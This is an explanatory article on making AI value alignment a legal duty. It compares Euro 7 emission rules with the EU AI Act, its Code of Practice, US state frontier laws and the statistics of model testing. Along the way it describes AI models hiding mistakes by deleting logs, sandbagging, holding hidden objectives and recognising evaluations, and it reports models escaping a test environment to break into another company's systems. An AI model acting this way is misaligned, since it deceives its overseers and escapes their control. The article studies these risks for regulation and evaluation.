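# Whether and how value alignment can be made a legal requirement for AI systems

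## Value alignment and the parts of an enforceable legal duty

Value alignment means building an AI system so that it acts on intended goals and values. The term exists because a modern AI system's behaviour comes from training a large neural network on data, not from code that developers write line by line. Training can produce behaviour that nobody wanted, such as a chatbot flattering its users, inventing facts or helping with a crime.

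Lawmakers have two main ways to try to prevent this. They can require pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a finished or nearly finished model before its release, or they can impose a design-phase duty, which is a legal duty about how developers build or train the system. A statute that required value alignment as such would impose a very broad design-phase duty. Whether anyone could enforce it depends on what the statute says about several ordinary legal details.

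### Choosing the values and getting the system to follow them

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, divide alignment into the normative problem of specifying the values a system should act on and the technical problem of making the system act on them. Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks a chatbot for a crash diet. The normative question is whether the chatbot should answer, refuse, or answer with a warning. Doctors, parents and civil libertarians may disagree, and no engineering experiment will settle the matter. If the developer chooses an answer with a warning, the technical question is whether the model gives the warning in Polish as well as English, and after two hours of conversation.

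An AI system can fail because the firm using it has bad goals or because the system does not pursue the firm's goals. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), an article on AI regulation, compares AI tools to dogs. In the first case, a firm has bad goals and the tool pursues them faithfully, like a dog whose owner taught it to bite. In the second, the firm and its regulator want the same thing but the tool's objective differs, like a badly trained dog. In the third, the tool acts against what both want, like a disobedient dog. Better engineering would help in the second and third cases but would make the tool more dangerous in the first.

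Neither problem has a general solution. On the technical side, Kolt and colleagues report that AI systems have become more reliable at many tasks but still produce false and biased output, yield to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, and sometimes conceal their misalignment. On the normative side, they object that companies mostly write the governing policies themselves, with too little public scrutiny, and they propose existing law as a more legitimate source of content.

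### Where values enter a model

An AI system picks up some values from its training data, before anyone tries to teach it how to behave. Developers choose which text, images and records to include. Coglianese and Crum describe an experimental hiring algorithm at Amazon that learned from historical records in which male applicants heavily outnumbered female ones. It recommended men disproportionately, a preference that presumably nobody at Amazon had chosen, and the company abandoned it.

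In the next stage, pretraining, a language model is given an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next fragment. After each error, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The training objective measures only accurate prediction, not honesty or kindness, so the model picks up moral attitudes, including ugly ones, only as patterns in what people have written.

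Most deliberate alignment work happens in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour with examples, feedback and written principles. People, and increasingly other AI systems, judge the model's answers against a list of specifications, and further training makes the approved kind of answer more likely. The method's weakness is that judges can reward only what looks good to them, which often includes flattery.

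The list may take the form of a model specification, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI calls its document a model spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A specification affects a model through post-training, where it is the standard for feedback. Kolt and colleagues add that some systems can also retrieve their specifications and reason about them before answering.

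Two more layers surround the trained model. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business using the model, places before the user's conversation. Filters screen the model's inputs and outputs. Both layers are quick to change because neither requires retraining, and a filter can block a harmful answer without changing the model's tendency to produce it. A company could therefore satisfy a legal duty about the *system's* output with a good filter, whereas a duty about the *model's* values would extend to how the model is trained.

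### The five parts of a duty

An enforceable duty specifies whom it binds, what standard they must meet, what evidence proves compliance, who checks, and what follows a breach. Vehicle emission limits are a good example because they specify all of this in some detail. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, has applied to new types of cars and vans since 29 November 2026 and will extend to new cars and vans generally a year later, with a longer delay for small manufacturers. Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) highlights the changes for brakes, tyres and batteries, but the older exhaust limit best shows how the parts of a duty fit together.

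The regulation binds the manufacturer. The standard for nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, is 60 milligrams per kilometre for a petrol passenger car and 80 for a diesel one. The evidence comes from tests that the regulation specifies, both on the road and in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed driving cycle. Manufacturers also sign declarations of compliance, and new cars must carry equipment that monitors their exhaust. The obligation continues after the car is sold. A car's main lifetime under the regulation is 160,000 kilometres or eight years, whichever comes first.

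National approval authorities must check and approve each type of vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it. Market surveillance authorities test vehicles already on sale. The European Commission can also run its own checks and order recalls across the Union, as Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect* explains.

A manufacturer that learns of a breach must correct it immediately and inform the authority that approved the vehicle. Member states may impose penalties, which they set in proportion to the seriousness of the breach and the number of vehicles involved. The Commission can also fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle, according to a European Parliament summary. The maximum fine for a vehicle type that sold 100,000 cars would therefore be €3 billion.

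The standard and the evidence depend on each other more than the list of parts suggests. A car emits different amounts when cold, when climbing and when driven hard, so a limit of "60 milligrams per kilometre" means little without specified conditions. The regulation therefore ties its limits to stated test conditions, and much of the work of writing the standard was writing the test.

### Three types of rule

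A legislature can pursue cleaner air without setting a limit on exhaust. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of an organisation's work at which the regulator intervenes: planning, acting or output.

A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call "technology-based" regulation, specifies the method or design a firm must use. For cars, it might require a particular catalytic converter. A performance-based rule sets a required result and lets the firm choose the method, as the limit of 60 milligrams does. A management-based rule requires an organisation to plan for, document and control its own risks.

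Food safety regulation is the clearest example of a management-based rule. In 1996 the United States Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry processors to analyse the hazards at every stage of production and identify the points where they could control them. Processors had to set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what they did when something went wrong. The firm chooses the limits and procedures. Inspectors can read the plan and records and take samples. They do not have to approve the plan in advance, but they can later find the firm in violation if the plan is inadequate or spoiled food leaves the plant.

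All of these types of rule could apply to AI. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a prescriptive rule requiring a chatbot to respond to requests for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis hotline. A performance-based rule could require an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other brake, though Coglianese and Crum think such tests are much harder to write for general-purpose models because people use them for so many different things. A management-based rule could require a developer to document a system's goals and possible failures, attack its own model during training to find weaknesses, and submit to outside audits. Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules for AI as a whole, with prescriptive rules for a few well-understood risks.

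Real statutes mix the types freely. Euro 7 sets limits on emissions and also prescribes monitoring equipment.

### Control before harm and liability after it

Rules also differ in whether they apply before or after harm occurs. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classifies licensing and pre-deployment testing as mainly preventive, and duties to report incidents or take down content as mainly responsive. Tort liability is both, because it lets an injured person sue for compensation after the harm, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to avoid causing it.

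Prevention is more valuable when harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for a remedy. But it requires someone to predict the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses, and a wrong prediction can produce a rule that forbids too much. Liability lets courts and legislators learn from actual cases, but only after people have been harmed, and some victims cannot afford a lawyer.

Liability fills the same five parts differently. The standard can be as general as reasonable care, because a court decides precisely what it requires when a case comes up. The developer may therefore find out only after the harm. The injured person has to bring the evidence, the court checks whether the developer met the standard, and damages follow if it did not.

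### Where evaluation and design duties fit

Pre-deployment evaluation by itself provides evidence, and a test result has legal consequences only if a rule attaches them. "Mandatory testing" can describe several kinds of law. A law that forbids the release of any model scoring above a fixed level on a test of how much it helps with biological weapons is a performance-based rule, with that level as its standard. A law that requires developers to choose suitable tests, run them and record the results, but sets no pass mark, is a management-based rule. A developer could comply with it while releasing a model that did badly. A law could also prescribe the exact test and still set no pass mark.

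A design-phase duty sets the standard for how developers must build or train a system, such as which data they may use, what feedback they must collect, and whether they must write a specification and train against it. The duty can be prescriptive, such as a fixed requirement for balanced training data, or management-based, such as a requirement to have a documented process for choosing principles and correcting departures from them.

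Much AI governance now focuses on the model. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* lists better testing, safeguards on inputs and outputs, and restricted access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) among the common practices. It also reports the argument that acting during training and at release can reduce later risks. Design-phase duties apply during training and evaluation usually happens at release, so a single policy may well use both.

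The two instruments can also overlap within a single rule, because a test can enforce a design duty. Alongside its limits, the European Union's regulation forbids manufacturers to build cars with a "manipulation strategy", which makes a car appear to comply in tests when it does not in ordinary driving. This bans a kind of design, but an inspector can look for a breach without reading the engine software, by comparing the car's emissions on the rollers and on the road. A large gap needs an explanation, but a small one is only limited evidence of compliance, because the inspector may have missed the conditions in which the car behaves differently.

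The crisis-hotline rule similarly governs how developers build the chatbot, and an official could check compliance by sending the chatbot a few thousand messages about self-harm and counting the replies that mention a hotline.

### A duty with two blanks

A statute might read, "The system shall be aligned with human values." The legislature could easily bind the developer, name an agency to check compliance and set a fine per system. It would still have to define the standard for alignment and the evidence that would show whether a system meets it, as a hypothetical hiring tool illustrates.

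Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Everyone involved agrees that the tool that chooses whom to interview should be fair. One developer believes that a fair tool makes no mistakes about either group, and builds one that invites exactly the qualified applicants, 50 men and 30 women. Another developer believes that a fair tool invites men and women at the same rate, and builds one that invites 40 of each. That tool has to turn away at least ten qualified men and invite at least ten unqualified women. Each tool is unfair by the other developer's definition.

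Both developers could declare in good faith that they had complied. This kind of disagreement extends beyond the example. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible with one another. The statute does not choose among them, so the agency cannot tell whether to count invitations or mistakes, and more testing would not help it decide.

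Fairness in hiring is also a comparatively narrow case. For a general-purpose chatbot, the agency would have to decide which values count and which takes priority when they conflict. It would also have to decide which conversations to sample, in which languages, and how many bad answers in a million amount to a breach. For nitrogen oxides, Euro 7 specifies the equivalent details: a unit of measurement, a set of driving conditions and a numerical limit.

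## How laws require testing before release

Laws in Europe and the United States on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, require developers to look for dangers before release or to publish a plan for doing so. Legislators have mostly avoided requiring developers to align their models.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed testing duty. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and two similar laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. The US federal government has no such statute, but since June 2026 it has had an arrangement that gives it early access to new models.

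When a law requires testing before release, someone has to determine which models it covers, which risks to test for, who runs the tests, what counts as a bad result, who decides on release and who reads the report. The developer makes most of these decisions first, and officials can usually object only afterwards.

### Which models the laws cover

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of very large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider counts the operations and notifies the European Commission. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission decides, and it can also apply the label to models below the threshold.

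SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher, and does not let officials add smaller models. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure New York uses. A young company could therefore spend heavily on a very capable model and avoid most of the law's duties because its revenue is still low.

The laws also differ on when the duty begins. The AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, according to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. SB 53 applies earlier, requiring a large developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight.

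### Which risks the developer must look for

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists these risks, though Article 55 does not. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other independent experts drafted the code's Safety and Security chapter.

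Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it meets Article 55 in some other adequate way.

Every signatory must examine four risks:

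- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers
- loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

It must also search for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and decide whether any are systemic.

An appendix to the Code lists possible sources of these risks, including ten "propensities", or tendencies in a model's behaviour. The first two are "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values (e.g. disregard for fundamental rights)". The list also includes discriminatory bias, inventing facts, manipulating or deceiving, colluding with other AI systems and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. Another propensity is "lawlessness", meaning that a model acts without reasonable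 regard for the legal duties a person would have in its place.

Value alignment appears in an official European text, but only as something whose absence might cause harm. The Code does not prohibit misaligned models or define human values beyond the example in brackets. A signatory must consider misalignment when identifying its model's risks, and its further duties depend on the risk it finds.

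The Code's testing requirements relate to value alignment most directly through loss of control. The Code names misalignment with human intent or values as one possible cause of loss of control, and every signatory must include loss of control in its list of risks. Each signatory must therefore write loss-of-control scenarios, run evaluations, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The evaluations can test what a model tends to do when it has a choice (its propensities) as well as what it is able to do (its capabilities).

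The safety chapter may require little for milder misalignment, such as a model's slight lean towards one party's view of pension reform. The signatory must assess whether the slant could do harm at scale across the Union and whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. If it reasonably concludes that the answer to either question is no, the chapter requires nothing more about the slant.

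California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A badly misaligned model might do some of these things, but the law defines the risk by its outcome, without reference to alignment or values.

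### Who runs the tests

Under all of these laws, the developer runs most of the tests. The Code adds outside evaluators, whom the developer chooses but who must be financially independent of it. The developer must give them enough computing power and time, and the Code suggests 20 business days for most tests. Where appropriate, evaluators also get the model's written reasoning, data on its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. With that version, they can look for abilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide and that somebody else could later uncover.

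A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when it searches early for a qualified evaluator and finds none, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison itself, partly by showing that the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks. The reference can be a model that went on the market before the Code existed, as long as there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

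The Code also requires that test results be reproducible and a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, and that the methods reduce the chance that a model underperforms on purpose. It leaves open the scientific question of whether existing tests can meet those standards.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An annual audit could still come months after a developer releases a particular model.

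### Who sets the pass mark

Under the Code, each signatory defines and justifies its own "tiers" of risk, and neither the Code nor Article 55 sets a score that a model must reach. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.

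The tiers must describe what a model can do, but taking its tendencies into account is optional. This makes a large difference to the duty concerning misalignment.

Suppose a developer tests a new model in simulated office work and finds that it sometimes deletes a log to hide a mistake from its supervisor. That looks like misalignment with human intent, so the developer has to consider it when assessing the risk of loss of control. Suppose the developer's first serious tier for that risk is the ability to copy itself to outside computers and keep running there unaided. If tests show that the model is far from able to do this, the developer could conclude that the risk is acceptable and release the model, even though it still sometimes deletes logs. The developer would have to report the relevant results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A more capable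 model with the same behavior might reach the tier, and then the developer would need safeguards strong enough to make the risk acceptable.

This arrangement is defensible because a weak model with bad tendencies cannot do much large-scale harm, and abilities are generally easier to measure than tendencies. But it means the Code treats misalignment mainly as something that makes dangerous abilities worse, so it could leave much ordinary misalignment unaddressed.

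Developers also set their own thresholds under SB 53. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, but the statute sets no minimum threshold for the framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the act dropped disclosures about testing that were in SB 1047, the state's failed earlier bill.

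*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, defends the general approach, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and government checks their claims. The report argues that AI changes so fast that early rules could lock in ineffective methods, and that SB 53 will produce evidence for better rules later. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure but a weaker one for never requiring more, since a state can check a company's claims in detail and still have no legal ground for objecting to a lenient threshold.

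The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and, as Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, brought the law closer to California's.

### The release decision and the report

A signatory of the Code may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The safeguards can include filtering the model's output, training it further, or removing training data that might produce bad tendencies. A bad test result can therefore lead a developer to change how it trains the model, although the developer chooses the remedy.

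The developer then sends a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the developer's model specification.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can release the model with an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. An AI developer can therefore submit its report and release its model on the same day, whereas a carmaker under Euro 7 has to wait for an authority to approve its vehicle.

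Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act after a model's release by evaluating it, restricting its access to the market, and fining its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in its top category and a much smaller share for the largest.

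Enforcement in Brussels has just begun. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of the most advanced models additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

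Developers must also report serious incidents. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, New York will allow 72 hours, and California generally allows 15 days. An incident in July 2026 showed how uncertain these duties still are. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai.

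Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office writes in *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether the break-in met the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its models during testing. A power to block releases would not have prevented the break-in, because the company was still testing when it happened.

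### Federal control without a statute

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the US government to examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The framework expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

Within weeks the government was controlling releases anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

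Officials have far more discretion here than under the European or state laws, and much less of the process is public. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Developers can't design a model to meet a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it consistently. Still, the episode shows that a government can stop a frontier release within days if it is willing to use a power meant for another purpose.

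The table compares the arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or arrangement | Must the developer test? | Who sets the pass mark? | Can a government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Yes | The developer, subject to later review by the Commission | Yes, by restricting or recalling a model |
| California SB 53 | Only as its own published plan provides | The developer | No |
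| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only as its own published plan provides | The developer | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Only as its own published plan provides, with annual audits from 2028 | The developer | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No, early access is voluntary | The government, which has not published one | Not under the order, but the Commerce Department has done so with export controls |

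The three state laws are similar enough that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them under the same headings: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In anticipation of a federal law, each also lets a developer meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). An earlier executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws, but the accounting firm KPMG considers it unclear whether these three will be among them.

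### Bills that would let governments stop a release

Three proposals in the US Congress would put federal control on a statutory footing. All would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes how they differ:

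- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. This is the closest of the three to the approval of a new car.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would begin only after 18 months.

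None of them had become law by early December.

California may move sooner. On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would amend SB 53 to require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. Testing would no longer depend on what each company had put in its plan. Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research would have to admit evaluators assigned by the state. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, could issue emergency orders to contain a critical incident. Companies would have to report such an incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

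According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of the bill, AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. It would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, as a catastrophic risk.

SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on the same day, would regulate the pace of development more than the safety of any one model. Developers would report monthly how they divide their computing power between safety research and making models more capable, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The bill would limit the computing power developers can devote to AI self-improvement and allow the Office of Emergency Services to restrict deployment of frontier models, as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

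Mowshowitz supports both bills but would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year ago, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. A commentator known as Roon likes AB 1 but worries about SB 27's caps on the share of computing power that may go to AI research. The legislature starts work on the bills on 4 January 2027, and both may change substantially before a vote.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

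Frontier testing laws are too new for anyone to know how well they work. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, has a longer record. It bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool.

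The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, the tool that invited 50 men and 30 women has an impact ratio of 0.6 for women (30% divided by 50%). The tool that invited 40 of each has a ratio of 1. The city chose this measure of fairness from the many available but set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

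Few employers posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that it does not, because federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in court. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

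The city could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025) found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. Complaints are also a poor way to find violations because applicants may never learn that software rejected them.

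A frontier regulator would at least know which companies to check, because few can afford to train such models and the AI Act makes them notify the Commission. But that knowledge did not help the city much. Its officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

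## What tests can and cannot show about a model's values

More careful officials would have enforced New York City's law better, but care alone would not fully solve the problem for frontier models, because a model's answers are only indirect evidence of the values it acts on. How much an evaluator can learn from those answers depends on the claim the test has to support.

### Ability, tendency and hidden objectives

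Suppose a regulator worries that a new model will help criminals break into computer networks. The regulator might want to know whether the model can do this, how often it agrees to when a user asks, or whether it has a hidden objective. A hidden objective is a goal that the model pursues but does not show in its ordinary answers, and it could one day lead the model to break into a network unasked.

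Ability is the easiest of these to prove. A model that breaks into a sealed test network once has shown that it can. Inability is harder to prove, because the model may have failed for some other reason. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what an evaluator has to assume before treating failed tasks as proof that a model is harmless: that the evaluator has thought of every route to harm, chosen tasks that any dangerous model could do, and got the model's best effort.

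Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse. Experts know roughly what criminals know, and evaluators can give themselves better access to the model than a criminal would have. They see no way at present to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route that no human considered or underperform on purpose.

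A tendency is how often a model behaves in a certain way, so one answer cannot establish it. It also varies with the product built around the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical medical products that use the same model. The first shows the doctor the model's immediate reply to a question about a drug interaction. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second is clearly safer, but a test of the model alone cannot distinguish the two products.

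Some tests do not measure what their names suggest. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Caban also cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers and government institutes do test for these abilities, but mostly with tests that outsiders cannot examine.

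The hardest claim to support is that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals a goal throughout a test gives the same answers as one without that goal.

### What 2,000 clean answers prove

Even under ideal conditions, a test of a tendency leaves some room for failure. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 2,000 independently chosen requests and gets no bad answers. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is

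(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting the probability of a clean run equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 2,000 answers, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.15%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty.

A model with a failure rate of 0.15% would fail 1,500 times in a million conversations. A regulator might accept that rate if the failures were bad recipes, but not if they were help with a pathogen. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the evaluator would need three million answers with no failures.

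The requests also have to be independent. If the evaluator wrote 20 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, the model might respond the same way to every version of a scenario. The 2,000 answers would then provide only about as much evidence as 20, and the upper bound would be about 14%.

The requests in a test have to resemble those the model will receive in use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI tests with crash tests. Physics implies that if a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, it will also protect them at lower speeds, so one crash is informative about many others. Nobody has a comparable theory for neural networks.

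Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a regulator who tests a talking toy with six requests. The three dangerous ones all contain the word "help". A model that refuses any request containing "help" gets a perfect score, but then tells a child how to build a bomb because the child's question doesn't contain that word.

A benchmark can indicate a model's future behaviour if its tests are a random sample of the requests the model will really receive. If the model passes all *n* tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such requests is below about 3/*n*. This bound does not depend on any theory of how the model works, so it goes too far to conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. But people find new uses for a model after its release, and attackers deliberately look for requests that the evaluator did not try. The bound is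 therefore least reliable for the kinds of misuse that frontier laws mainly address.

### When a passed test changes nothing

A larger sample does not help if a model with a hidden objective is just as likely to pass as a model without one. In that case, under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, a pass does not change the probability that the model has a hidden objective.

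Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden objective. Their test sometimes raises false alarms, so a model without a hidden objective passes 95% of the time. Let *h* be the chance that a model with one passes. After a pass, the probability that the model has a hidden objective is

0.10 × *h* / (0.10 × *h* + 0.90 × 0.95)

| How often a model with a hidden objective passes (*h*) | Chance that the model has one, after a pass |
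|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 95% | 10% |

The test is very useful if *h* is 5%, but if *h* is 95%, it leaves the evaluators as uncertain as before, and a hundred more tests with equal pass rates would not help.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a good test useless. Suppose a model with a hidden objective recognises nine tests in ten and passes all of those, but fails half of the rest. Its overall pass rate is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5), or 95%. If models without a hidden objective also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves a 10% probability of a hidden objective unchanged. A pass would have cut that probability to 5.5% if the model had recognised none of the tests.

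A model's failure on a test can be very informative, even if the tests it passed showed little. If an evaluator catches a model deliberately planting an error in its supervisor's code, that is direct evidence of a bad tendency.

### How Volkswagen passed its emission tests

Regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that detected official emission tests. When the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure matched a laboratory test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

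The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they showed little about how the cars behaved on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable testing equipment on board. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the truth only when American officials threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

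An AI regulator could likewise compare a model's test results with records of its real use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that switched the emissions controls, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could show that people at the company had intended to cheat. But a model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and its developer could not find the cause by reading code. A law that punished only deliberate deception, as in Volkswagen's case, would not apply to that developer.

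A language model also has far more information than a car does for detecting a test. Volkswagen's software relied on a handful of sensor readings, while a model can use every word and file it has access to. An evaluator who wants a realistic test has to make all of them plausible.

### Current evidence from tests of frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found frequent signs of evaluation awareness. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The 96% figure measures how often Claude considered the question, not how often this affected its behaviour.

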